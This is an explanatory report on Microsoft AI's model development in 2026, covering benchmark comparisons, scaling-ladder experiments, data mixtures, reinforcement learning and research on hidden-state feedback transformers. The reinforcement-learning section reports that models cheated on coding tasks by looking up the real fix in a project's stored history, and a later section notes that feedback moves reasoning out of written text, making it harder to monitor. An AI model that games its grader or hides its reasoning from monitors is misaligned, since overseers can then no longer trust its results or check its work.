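"In the same ballpark" is also a weaker claim than the one from October, when Suleyman told staff that Microsoft's model was better. Both could be true, because the two comparisons may have used different texts, and a model can be ahead on one collection and slightly behind on another. He may also have chosen more diplomatic words for a public reply to OpenAI. The weaker claim is safer to rely on because it is based on a test that OpenAI chose.

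A base model's loss is a good measure of pre-training because nobody has to judge the answers, and a confident tone or pleasing layout can't improve the score. Loss also changes smoothly, so it can show small differences that a pass-or-fail test might miss.

It is only comparable between models, though, if both predict the same text and neither was trained on that text. The results also need a common unit, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. One way to correct for this is to divide each model's total by the number of characters in the text.

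Training data can also affect the result. Microsoft AI kept AI-written text out of MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training. If it did the same for MAI-Base-2, and if OpenAI's evaluation set is mostly human writing, the model was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on. A rival trained partly on synthetic exercises could have a higher loss on human text and still be better at solving problems.

The larger limitation is that a base model's loss measures how well it predicts text, not how well it does work. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, and companies differ a great deal in how well they carry out that stage. A better base model usually gives a better product if the later stages are equal, but MAI-Base-2 had not yet gone through them, and OpenAI had far more experience with them. The score of 0.819 is good evidence that Microsoft can pre-train a model nearly as well as OpenAI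 could in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't show which company's assistant a customer should buy.

### Microsoft's models in December 2026

The best evidence about a current Microsoft product concerns MAI Code 2, a programming model that Microsoft AI released on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) states that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price.

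Those percentages come from an average over four programming tests, and the scores on the individual tests differ a lot. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists each score.

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |

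MAI Code 2 beats Opus 5.5 on the two tests where both models score well and loses on the two where both score poorly. The gap is largest on SWE-Atlas, whose tasks involve navigating a whole software project. Microsoft ran all the tests in its own GitHub Copilot command-line tool rather than in the software Anthropic builds for Opus 5.5. When Aleinikov wrote, Artificial Analysis had not yet added MAI Code 2 to its independent index.

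GitHub (2026), the Microsoft subsidiary that runs Copilot, recommends MAI Code 2 for tasks including deep debugging and "repository-wide reasoning". Recommending it for repository-wide reasoning is generous, given the SWE-Atlas result. Microsoft is more cautious about the hardest work and has said that the new coding models are not yet tuned for fundamental science or for agents that work alone for very long periods, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026).

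Microsoft's price comparison also needs correcting, because it uses a 50% discount that ends in May 2027. At full price, MAI Code 2 would cost about 10% as much per task as Opus 5.5 and about 80% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer might well pay the difference for GPT-6.1 Sol, which is slightly better. So the case for MAI Code 2 as a cheap substitute is fairly weak against OpenAI but strong against Anthropic, the supplier whose bills Suleyman most wants to eliminate.

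The two rivals in the comparison are not their makers' best models either. The strongest public models in early December are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Microsoft reports that its specialised security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beat an earlier Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, on a test called CyberGymE2E at less than 2% of the cost per task. A model built for one field can beat a general model in that field, as MAI-Code-1-Flash nearly did in June.

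Microsoft has no general model comparable to those three. In mid-November its website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model. That model's favourable comparisons were with Claude 4.6, and it is now well behind the frontier. Microsoft sells competitive models for everyday programming and some specialised tasks, usually at a low price, and it has a base model close to the one OpenAI was using in the summer. As of October, it had given no release date for an assistant built on that base.

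## How does Microsoft AI decide what to change in a model?

If Suleyman's figures for MAI-Base-2 are right, Microsoft AI has been improving its methods as well as buying chips. The division's June report on MAI-Thinking-1, subtitled *Building a Hill-Climbing Machine*, explains how it chooses those improvements. In computing, hill climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the result improves, and repeating. Microsoft AI applies this to a model's design, training data and reinforcement learning. The hard part is telling whether a change that helps a small model will also help one that costs a thousand times as much to train.

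### The scaling ladder

Each round starts from a baseline, the best design so far. Engineers train it at several sizes, producing a series of models called the scaling ladder. On the June ladder, the number of layers determines almost everything else about a model. For instance, a model's width is its number of layers times 256/3, so a 12-layer model is 1,024 numbers wide and a 78-layer model is 6,656 wide. Because the proportions stay fixed, differences between the models come from size rather than shape.

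Every model in an experiment also gets the same number of training tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 when testing a new design. A larger model therefore gets more tokens, and its training compute grows with the square of its active parameter count. MAI-Thinking-1 itself got about 860 tokens per active parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run once customers use it. The compute figures below are estimates that assume 100 tokens per active parameter and six operations per active parameter per token.

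| Layers | Active parameters | Total parameters | Compute (operations) | Share of MAI-Thinking-1's main run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 365 million | 3.9 billion | 8 × 10^19 | 0.001% |
| 18 | 760 million | 13 billion | 3.5 × 10^20 | 0.006% |
| 24 | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 1.4 × 10^21 | 0.02% |
| 30 | 2.6 billion | 58 billion | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.06% |
| 36 | 4.0 billion | 100 billion | 9.6 × 10^21 | 0.15% |
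| 42 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.4% |
| 66 | 21.7 billion | 615 billion | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.5% |
| 78 | 35.6 billion | 1,015 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 12% |

Engineers fit the scaling law, L = f(C) = A·C^(−α) + E, to the baseline's results. They then train the new design, the candidate, at several of the same sizes. For each candidate model they record the compute it used, C′, and the loss it reached, L′, and work out how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that by C′ gives the efficiency gain:

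EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

Here f⁻¹ is the scaling law solved for compute, so f⁻¹(L′) = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose A is 0.4, α is 0.16 and E is 0.6, and one unit of compute is one small training run. With one unit, the baseline reaches a loss of 1.00 and the candidate reaches 0.98. The baseline would need (0.4 / 0.38)^6.25, or about 1.38 units, to reach 0.98, so the candidate's efficiency gain is 1.38.

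With this exponent, a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the efficiency gain by about 6%. Microsoft AI reduces one source of error by making training exactly reproducible, so that two runs with the same settings on the same machines produce identical models. This makes training slower. Even a reproducible run depends on the random numbers it starts from, so a candidate can still do well by chance.

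Engineers calculate the efficiency gain from a proposed change at several levels of compute and adopt the change only if the gain persists as compute grows. The change then becomes part of the baseline for the next round.

The filter guards against gains that shrink as models get larger, a problem Microsoft AI warns about. A candidate that scores 1.4 on the smallest rung, 1.2 on the next and 1.1 on the one after that would probably save nothing on the final run.

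### What counts as better

The loss in these comparisons is an average over nearly 40 private collections of text, including Microsoft's own code, worked solutions to graduate-level science problems, and conversations between people and earlier models. Coding counts for half of the average, mathematics and science 17.5% each, general knowledge 10%, and languages other than English 5%. A change that made a model much better at Polish but slightly worse at Python would probably fail. The weighting is a commercial choice, and Microsoft AI says openly that it reflects the company's priorities.

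Microsoft AI prefers loss to exam scores partly because of the compute needed to have a model write out its answers. Exam scores can also depend on trivial formatting details. In one popular programming test, the instructions and the problems use different invisible characters to end a line, which can confuse a model that hasn't yet learned to take tests.

The disadvantage is that a method might improve reasoning after reinforcement learning while barely lowering the pre-training loss. Microsoft AI acknowledges that nobody knows which early measurements best predict how useful the finished model will be. It based at least one pre-training decision on later results. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to about a hundredth of its peak by the end of pre-training. Microsoft AI stopped at a tenth because this gave better results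 after reinforcement learning.

### When operations and time disagree

MAI-Thinking-1 alternates mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their experts for each token, with dense layers, which use all of the layer's parameters. Microsoft AI compared this layout with two versions of the more common design, which has experts in every layer, keeping the ratio of total to active parameters similar. One version had 384 experts and used 8 for each token. The other used 7 of the 384 plus a shared expert that processes every token.

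| Design | Efficiency gain, counting operations | Efficiency gain, counting time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, plus a shared expert | 1.03 | 0.82 |

With the shared expert, the alternating layout would have needed 3% more operations than the common design to reach the same loss, but only 82% of the time on Microsoft's machines. The likely reason is that a mixture-of-experts layer has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results, which takes time but adds few operations.

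Microsoft AI normally counts operations, which is fair to new ideas because engineers have often spent years making an established design run fast. Timing that design against a new one mostly measures this past effort, while counting operations shows how the two would compare if both had received the same engineering work. In this case, though, Microsoft AI went by time and kept the alternating layout. That seems sensible, since the possible gain was only 3% and could be partly chance.

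The published scores come from the four smallest model sizes on the scaling ladder. If those models were trained on the usual 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, MAI-Thinking-1's main run used roughly 800 to 1,500 times as much compute as the largest of them. Extrapolating from several model sizes is safer than extrapolating from one, but the gap is still very large.

The experiment also shows that hill climbing can easily miss a design that needs several changes at once. Putting experts in every layer lowered efficiency to 0.94, and adding a shared expert to the alternating layout brought little or no benefit. An engineer who tried each change separately would have rejected both, but together they gave an efficiency of 1.03. With dozens of possible changes, there are too many combinations to try them all.

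Load balancing, which spreads tokens evenly among the experts, caused a similar problem. The best method in Microsoft AI's tests depended on whether each expert had a limit on how many tokens it could take. The team eventually removed the limit.

### Changes that first made training slower

Removing that limit was one of several changes that made the model more efficient in theory but required engineers to rewrite the underlying software. Microsoft AI lists the large changes between the second version of its design and the fifth, which became MAI-Thinking-1. Utilisation here means the share of the chips' advertised speed that training achieved.

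| Version | Main change | Efficiency gain over version 2 | Utilisation at first | Utilisation after engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | First version on GB200 chips | 1.00 | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | No limit on tokens per expert | 1.40 | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 512 experts instead of 192, working on compressed data | 1.69 | 16% | 20% |
| 5 | Larger model | 1.69 | 18% | 20% |

Version 4 is the interesting one. It needed about 17% fewer operations than version 3 for the same loss, but at first it ran so inefficiently that it was probably slower overall. Multiplying the efficiency gain by the change in utilisation gives about 0.88. After engineers had rewritten parts of the software, the same calculation gives about 1.10. (Version 4 also ran on twice as many chips, which tends to lower utilisation, so the design may not deserve all the blame for the slow start.)

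Microsoft AI kept version 4 even though its existing software ran that version badly. It did the work version 4 required, presumably because the possible gain was about 20%, not 3%.

The team passed up some changes that would have improved the model further. Compared with 256 experts, the 512 it chose had an efficiency gain of about 1.19, while 1,024 had a gain of about 1.35. The team also found that the model was somewhat better with tokenizers (which split text into tokens) it had trained itself, but it used one from OpenAI because its existing tools already worked with it.

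### Choosing the data

A training collection has hundreds of sources, and their proportions matter because adding more code, for example, usually means including less of something else. Microsoft AI first tests sources one at a time by training a model on a mixture in which half the text comes from that source. It then tests the source within the full mixture on the ladder.

To choose the proportions, the team trained several thousand small models with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters, each on a different mixture, and looked for the mixture with the lowest weighted loss. It grouped the sources into about ten categories and alternated between adjusting the balance between categories and adjusting the proportions within a category, such as the balance between complete code files and proposed changes to code. No dataset could appear more than eight times, because a model trained on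 the same text too often starts to memorise it.

Code made up 55% of the final mixture, close to its weight in the loss. Training went through the average mathematics text more than five times, because good mathematics text is scarce. It used only about 6% of the available general text in other languages.

Choosing a data mixture with small models can fail because the best mixture for them may not be the best for a large one. Microsoft AI found this with an earlier generation of models, for which it prepared one mixture with about 50% code and another with much more science and mathematics. In small models, the science mixture gave a lower loss on science text, as expected. The team then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters, one on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens each. The science mixture led on science for about the first half of training, but the code mixture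 finished ahead.

Microsoft AI traced the likely cause to two sources of good but repetitive science text. They made up 11.8% of the science mixture, about 2.4 trillion tokens, and 0.3% of the other mixture. It hypothesizes that a small model still had plenty to learn from this text, while the larger model soon learned what it could from it. That explanation fits the result, but a third large run without the two sources would have tested it properly.

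Such a run would have needed a lot of compute. Each of the two large models took about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, so together they used almost 90% as much compute as MAI-Thinking-1's main training run. The team may have had other uses for the models, but that is still a lot for an experiment that disproved one of the assumptions behind it.

Microsoft AI then paid more attention to how each mixture's results changed with scale. In the final selection, it retrained the best few candidates with 2.8 times the compute of the earlier search, and the same candidate came first. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the reversal occurred between models with 5 billion and 23 billion active parameters, which is a bigger step than 2.8 times.

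### Reinforcement learning as a long climb

After pre-training a base model, Microsoft AI trained three specialist models from it. One learned mathematics, science and competitive programming, another learned software engineering and tool use, and the third learned to be helpful and safe. The team calls each of these long training runs a climb. It then trained a single model on the specialists' answers and finished with a short climb covering all of these areas.

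The basic method, GRPO, comes from researchers at DeepSeek. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, 128 in this case. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation. If 32 answers are right and score 1, and the other 96 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

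If nearly all the answers to a problem are right, or nearly all wrong, comparing them teaches the model little. So the model first writes 16 answers, and the software drops the problem if none is correct or more than 12 are. A second check, on the full group of answers, keeps the problem only if 10% to 80% of them are correct. As the model improves, these checks remove easier problems and let in harder ones.

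Improving a model through a long training run requires a huge supply of problems that software can grade. For software engineering, the team started with 102 million proposed changes to public projects on GitHub and looked for those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. It then rebuilt each project as it was before the change and checked that the tests failed without the fix and passed with it. That left 265,617 usable tasks. The models also found ways to cheat, such as looking up the real fix in a project's stored history, so the team deleted the later history from each task.

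Long training runs sometimes collapsed, so Microsoft AI added two controls to GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used. One keeps the model's choices from becoming too random or too repetitive, and the other prevents rare extreme adjustments from ruining the run. Microsoft AI also developed a way to restart training, using about a million of the old model's successful answers to train a fresh copy of the base model. The same method can transfer progress to a better base model when one becomes available.

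The team seems to have judged these changes mainly by whether training stayed stable and scores kept rising, without testing them on a series of increasingly large models. Some results were unexpected. Answers with wrong conclusions were about as useful for restarting training as correct ones. Practice on science problems helped with software engineering, but not the other way around.

Microsoft has continued to build tools for this stage. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* describes an in-house system for very long reinforcement learning runs, which Microsoft now uses with MAI-Base-2.

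### What changed for MAI-Base-2

The October post, *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*, reports that Microsoft AI reversed its decision about experts and put them in every layer of MAI-Base-2, a layout it had rejected in June because it was slower. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, a French report on the post, engineers had raised the utilisation of those layers from 24% to 35% by improving how the software managed memory and shared work among the experts.

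That is a speed-up of about 46% for the expert layers. In June, the common design had needed to run about 22% faster to match the alternating layout. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the alternating layout also has expert layers and would have sped up somewhat too, but they make it easy to see why the June result, which depended on the software of the time, reversed when the software changed.

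Microsoft AI also replaced AdamW, the algorithm that had adjusted MAI-Thinking-1's parameters, with a newer one called Muon. Muon was expected to make training steadier and more efficient, but it needed several modifications to limit traffic between chips. So Microsoft AI does sometimes rebuild its software for a new method.

Le Monde Informatique reports that, by Microsoft's measurements, MAI-Base-2 was between 6.3 and 12.7 times as compute-efficient as the base model of MAI-Thinking-1. The new layout can't explain much of that gain, because higher utilisation saves time but not operations, and in June the layout had saved only about 3% of operations. Most of the gain must have come from Muon, better data and other changes.

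The MAI-Base-2 run would have taken about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at 20% utilisation, roughly four times the main run of MAI-Thinking-1, or about six times at 30% utilisation. The efficiency gain therefore means that better methods, including better data, contributed at least as much to MAI-Base-2 as extra compute did. The size of that gain is uncertain because it depends on where the fitted curve puts the irreducible loss, and a small error there matters more as a model gets closer to that floor. But even if the true gain were half the reported one, it would be hard to describe MAI-Base-2 as the same method with more compute.

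Microsoft used part of the efficiency gain to train a larger model instead of making the training run cheaper. Better methods make each additional chip more valuable, so a division that believes in scaling has good reason to look for them.

### Is this "aggressively not research"?

Taken literally, Langford's phrase is wrong. Microsoft AI ran controlled experiments, abandoned an assumption when a costly test contradicted it, and published the details in a report of more than 100 pages, which could yield several academic papers. Some of the findings go against common practice. For example, the model improved with 15% dropout, which means randomly switching off 15% of each layer's output during training, although large language models usually use less.

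Langford's complaint makes more sense as a claim about where the ideas come from. Microsoft AI writes that it favours "simple, scalable recipes", and it took most of the main parts of MAI-Thinking-1 from other people's work. The pattern of attention layers, which let a model relate distant words to each other, comes from Google's Gemma 3. The compressed experts come from Nvidia, and GRPO comes from DeepSeek. Microsoft AI carefully selected, combined and tuned these parts, but other researchers had already taken the risk of testing whether they worked. In the Build keynote, as Microsoft AI published it, Suleyman told customers that using the hill-climbing machine means "disciplined, relentless engineering", which is also a good description of much of the June report.

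The filter favours familiar ideas in some respects. A new design usually needs its own settings, such as a different learning rate, and can look bad until somebody finds them. It may also need new software to run at a reasonable speed. Microsoft AI develops its models together with Microsoft's chips, which makes current designs cheaper and raises the standard an unusual one has to meet. Muon and version 4 got the necessary engineering, but Muon had a track record elsewhere and version 4 had already shown a large gain on paper. That work would have been harder to justify for an idea with neither.

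The filter could also help an unusual idea that gets better with scale. A design that improves the exponent α will score higher on each successive rung, even if it starts behind. The code-heavy data mixture behaved roughly this way.

Marin, a much smaller project, shows that such a test can be combined with more adventurous choices. Its model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and its developers at Open Athena publish their experiments as they go. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team grew from one full-time employee to ten in a year. The team also relies on scaling laws and publishes its predictions before the training run, which makes them harder to adjust afterwards. One earlier model finished within 1% of its predicted loss.

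Marin's earlier model also saved less time than its operation count suggested. It was 6.7 times as efficient as the old recipe in theory, but only 3.6 times as efficient on the chips the team used, which was still a very good reason to switch.

The design of the 535-billion-parameter model is less conventional than Microsoft's. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists Muon among the standard components, only weeks after Microsoft announced its own switch to it. The less standard ones include a modified form of attention, short filters that mix neighbouring tokens, and an optimiser called Hyperball. These may not all have been good choices, but a team of about ten tested them and used them in its largest run. Careful scaling tests don't force a laboratory to be conservative, because people propose the ideas and managers decide which ones to test.

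Langford reported that he could not get new methods "even seriously considered", though a first test on Microsoft AI's ladder takes little compute. Training a candidate on the four smallest rungs takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.1% of the main run of MAI-Thinking-1, and the chips used for that run could do it in about 25 minutes. The engineers' time would cost more than the compute, particularly for a design that needs new software. Langford's lab arrived too late for MAI-Base-2, but Microsoft AI easily had enough compute to test its methods for the next model. If the division's leaders refused, a shortage of compute is a poor explanation.

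## What new methods was AI Frontiers working on, and what did the tests show?

Langford names three methods from his group in New York that he thinks could improve large models: next-latent prediction, the Full-Bandwidth Transformer and Dion3. These projects were unusual for AI Frontiers, which is best known for products that other people can use, such as the agent framework AutoGen, the Fara models that operate a computer, and the small Phi models. Microsoft Research also lists Magentic-One, a ready-made team of agents, and Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for studying how agents trade. The applied work also helped the speculative work, since the New York group trained its Full-Bandwidth Transformers on the data mixture from Phi-4.

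### Next-latent prediction

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so ordinary training doesn't require it to keep a compact summary of the text so far. It can instead learn shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a second training task that rewards a good summary.

They wanted to improve a summary called the hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer produces at each token and that the model uses to calculate its prediction. They attached a small extra network to the transformer. At each token, this network takes the current hidden state and the actual next token, and predicts the next hidden state. The training algorithm penalises the difference between the predicted state and the actual one. It adjusts both the transformer and the small network, so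 the transformer learns to produce states that make the next state easy to predict. The small network can also use its own predictions as input to predict two or eight states ahead. After training, developers can discard it, and the transformer needs no more computation than usual.

Teoh and his co-authors prove that if a model did both tasks perfectly, each hidden state would contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future. The hidden state would give the probabilities of the next token. The state and that token together would give the next state, which would give the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the text, so nothing else about the past would be needed. Real models do neither task perfectly, so the proof explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

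The method did well on puzzles that require planning. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50. A standard transformer solved 33% of the problems, and one that also learned to predict its next hidden state solved 55%. Another task was to find the right path through a star-shaped network, and the new method was the only one of the methods compared that solved nearly every problem in all three versions.

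Another test used directions for random taxi routes in Manhattan. All the models learned to choose legal turns. Teoh and colleagues then replaced 75% of each model's turns with random legal ones, to see whether it could still find its destination. The standard model produced a valid route 85% of the time and the new one 95%. Multi-token prediction, an existing method that trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, also reached 95%. On Countdown, when both methods looked eight steps ahead, multi-token prediction scored 57% and the new method 59%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from looking ahead at all, with the hidden states mattering most when the model looks only one step ahead.

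The results on ordinary text were much weaker. The group trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The better of the two new models averaged 59.2% on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% for the standard model. On held-out text of the same kind as the training data, the new model had a higher loss than the standard model, 2.39 against 2.35. By Kaplan's exponent, a standard model could reach the new model's loss with roughly three-quarters of the compute. A method with that result would fail on Microsoft AI's scaling ladder, regardless of its results on taxi routes.

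Instead of discarding the small network, developers can also have it draft the next few tokens, which the full model then checks all at once. This made the model write 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast, depending on the kind of text. Multi-token prediction, the existing practice, also allows this and gave a speed-up of about 1.7 times with the same training horizon, so the new method was 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. This may be the most valuable result in the paper for a company that serves models to hundreds of millions of people, and it would not show up in a comparison of pre-training losses.

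### The Full-Bandwidth Transformer

When the small network ran repeatedly on its own output, its states stabilized, which suggested that a transformer could learn to reuse its own hidden states. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built such a transformer in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*.

When a standard transformer writes, it calculates a hidden state at the top layer, uses it to choose a token, and then sends only the token back to the bottom layer. In Wang's models, the hidden state is a list of 1,536 numbers, while the token is one choice out of 100,352, which carries at most 17 bits of information. The model keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what the layers below it worked out. If the model reached a useful conclusion in its top layer and didn't write it down, the lower layers have to work it out again at the next token.

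The Full-Bandwidth Transformer sends the hidden state back along with the token:

input = (W_H · h) ⊙ σ(W_G · e)

Here h is the hidden state from the previous token, and e is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token just chosen. W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The token therefore controls how much of each of the 1,536 numbers in the previous state is kept.

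This adds only two matrix multiplications per token when the model is in use. In a speed test on one Nvidia H100 chip, the model generated 209 tokens per second instead of 214.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether feedback gets the information to the model's first layer. They gave a model short texts that stated a required count and a completed count, followed by filler and a colon. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the first layer's input whether the counts matched. Without feedback, the classifier was near chance, because every text ended with the same colon. With feedback, it was right 99.6% of the time. They note that this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

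### How to train it in parallel

The main difficulty with feedback is training. A standard transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, because the text is already known. With feedback, processing the 500th token requires the hidden state from the 499th, which requires the one from the 498th, and so on. Processing tokens one at a time would make training on hundreds of billions of them impractically slow.

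Wang's group approximates the sequence with a few parallel passes. The first pass is ordinary training without feedback and produces a hidden state at every token. The software shifts these states one place to the right, combines each with the token there, and runs the passage again. A third pass does the same with the states from the second. The training loss includes the predictions from every pass, so the model can still work without feedback.

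Each pass takes as much compute as an ordinary training step, so the group uses a single pass for the first 75% of training. In the one of its two main schedules that uses less compute, the next 22% uses two passes and the last 3% uses three, which raises total compute by 28%. Using three passes for the whole final quarter raises it by 50%.

Models trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback ran for longer. A model that used three passes for 3% of its training stayed stable through 1,000 rounds of feedback after training on 200 billion tokens. But the same schedule failed at 400 billion tokens, and the group had to use either the schedule that required more compute or four passes at the end. Nobody knows exactly why three passes are usually enough.

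### Results on models with a billion parameters

Wang's group trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, and standard models of the same size on up to a trillion. The group then briefly trained the models as assistants and evaluated them on two mathematics and two programming tests. The scores below are for runs that used feedback only while generating the answer and processed the question in the ordinary way. Compute is in billions of token-passes, so a token that goes through the model twice counts as two.

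| | Feedback, 200 billion tokens | Standard, 400 billion | Feedback, 400 billion | Standard, 1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training compute | 256 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.9% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 45.6% | 46.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.1% | 44.9% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.8% | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

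The feedback model trained on 200 billion tokens nearly matched the standard model trained on 400 billion, with 64% of the pre-training compute, which would be an efficiency gain of about 1.5 times. The gain shrinks a little if you count the assistant training, where the feedback models made three passes over all 18 billion tokens and the standard models made one. The feedback model trained on 400 billion tokens matched or beat the trillion-token model in mathematics but fell short in programming.

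Some of these differences are small. The 1.6-point lead on MATH-500 is eight problems out of 500. The trillion-token model also trained with batches four times as large, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Wang's summary is more cautious than the table: the feedback models match or approach standard models trained on about 50% more tokens. If that figure is right, the extra passes use up most or all of the compute the method saves, and the benefit is a better model from the same amount of text.

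Reading the question twice, with feedback on the second pass, further raised the 400-billion-token model's GSM8K score from 70.7% to 73.1%, but doubled the work of processing the question. Feedback also shortened the models' written reasoning in some tests, as expected if they carry more of it in the hidden state, although the effect weakened after assistant training. Wang's group notes that this makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

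Two limits would matter to Microsoft AI in particular. The current design doesn't work with multi-token prediction, so a company that uses this to speed up its models would have to give it up or find a way to combine the two. Feedback also complicates reinforcement learning. When the algorithm learns from answers that an earlier version of the model wrote, it has to calculate how probable those answers are under the current version. A standard transformer can do this for a whole answer at once, but with feedback each token depends on the hidden state before it. Wang's group found that three parallel passes give a good approximation, but it didn't train a model this way. Microsoft AI puts its models through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, so this could be a much bigger obstacle than the 2% slowdown in generation.

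### An outside test

In November, Xiong, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Yale tried the same design on different models and got a smaller benefit (*Attention Latent Feedback*, 2026). They trained mixture-of-experts models in three sizes, with settings from the open project Marin. They trained each model on 791 tokens per active parameter, close to the 860 that Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1.

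The Full-Bandwidth Transformer lowered the loss by 0.013 or 0.014 at all three sizes. The gain didn't shrink as the models grew, which is encouraging. But at the smallest size, a standard transformer reached the same loss with 1.18 times as many tokens, while the Full-Bandwidth Transformer's extra passes raised training compute by about 25%. The standard transformer therefore needed slightly less compute to reach the same loss, about 0.94 times as much.

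Xiong and colleagues were promoting their own design, in which every layer can use what the deeper layers computed at the previous token. This gave them a reason to want the older design to look weak, but they seem to have treated it fairly, since they used the version of its recipe that gave the lower loss. Their design was worth 1.38 times as many tokens for the same extra passes, an efficiency gain of 1.10. Wang's group feeds back the top layer, but Xiong and colleagues found that a state from slightly lower down worked better in a simplified version of the feedback, perhaps because the top layer specialises in choosing the next token.

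The estimates of the efficiency gain, about 1.5 and about 0.94, may differ partly because the tests differed. Wang's group measured how well models wrote answers, while Xiong's group measured how well they predicted existing text. But Wang's group also reports that its models, when they made extra passes over the text, matched the loss of standard models with twice the tokens, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

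Depth may be part of the explanation. Wang's models have 24 layers and Xiong's have between 8 and 12, and a top layer that builds on more computation should have more to pass back. Attention is another possible explanation. In Wang's models, five out of six layers can attend to only the last 2,048 tokens, so feedback gives older information an extra route, and the group itself suggests that the method suits such models. If so, Microsoft AI could benefit, because it adopted the Gemma 3 pattern, which has the same ratio of short-range to full attention. But nobody has tested either explanation, and the benefit didn't grow between Xiong's 8-layer and 12-layer models.

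Xiong's group also found a problem for chat assistants, which would use feedback while writing but not while reading messages, and so would switch repeatedly between two kinds of input. Wang's group prepared its models for this by leaving feedback off at the beginning of some training passages. In Xiong's test, doing this raised the loss by 0.010, which cancelled most of the method's gain. Without that preparation, the model did worse than a standard transformer when it had to switch repeatedly.

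Researchers also disagree about whether two or three training passes are enough. *The Temporal Residual* (2026), a paper on adding feedback to models that have already finished pre-training, uses six. It reports that models trained with few passes do well at that number of passes but get worse as the feedback continues towards a steady state, the condition in which a model generates text. Xiong's group saw only a slight effect of this kind in the Full-Bandwidth Transformer, whose loss rose by 0.0012 after the second pass and soon levelled off.

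### Is feedback worth a model twice the size?

Langford makes a larger claim for Recycler, a closely related design from ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's AI research arm. The paper's title describes Recycler as "Cost-Free Latent Reasoning via Hidden State Recycling". According to Xiong's group, Recycler passes the previous hidden state through a learned matrix and adds the result to the new token's embedding, while the Full-Bandwidth Transformer multiplies the two. Recycler also needs several training passes, so "cost-free" can only apply to running the model after training.

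Langford writes that ByteDance's experiments "suggest" that such a model "might be comparable to a model of twice the size". His post doesn't give the size of ByteDance's models, the tests used or how much training each model received, so the claim is hard to evaluate. Neither of the other groups reports a comparable result.

Wang's group made its controlled comparisons with standard models of the same size that had more training text. It also lists scores for larger models from other developers, such as Qwen3 1.7B, but their training differed in many other ways, so the scores don't show how much larger a standard model would have to be to match one with feedback. The difference between more text and a larger model matters for Langford's argument because he goes on to ask what halving the cost of both training and running a model would be worth. A model that matches one with twice the training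 text needs less text, and perhaps less training compute, but costs as much to run as before. To be cheaper to run for the same ability, it would have to match a larger model.

Xiong's results include standard models of different sizes, so the gains from the new methods can be roughly compared with those from scaling. Going from 61 million to 102 million active parameters, with a proportional increase in text, lowered the loss by 0.118. The Full-Bandwidth Transformer lowered the smaller model's loss by 0.013, about as much as making the model 6% larger. Xiong's group also tried a Recycler-style connection on its own, which lowered the loss by 0.019, equivalent to making the model about 9% larger.

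A 9% gain is far less than 100%. Feedback could help more with reasoning than with predicting text, and help large models more than small ones, so ByteDance may well have found a case where the gain was 100%. But the published evidence from elsewhere doesn't support using that figure as a general estimate, and Langford was right to write "might".

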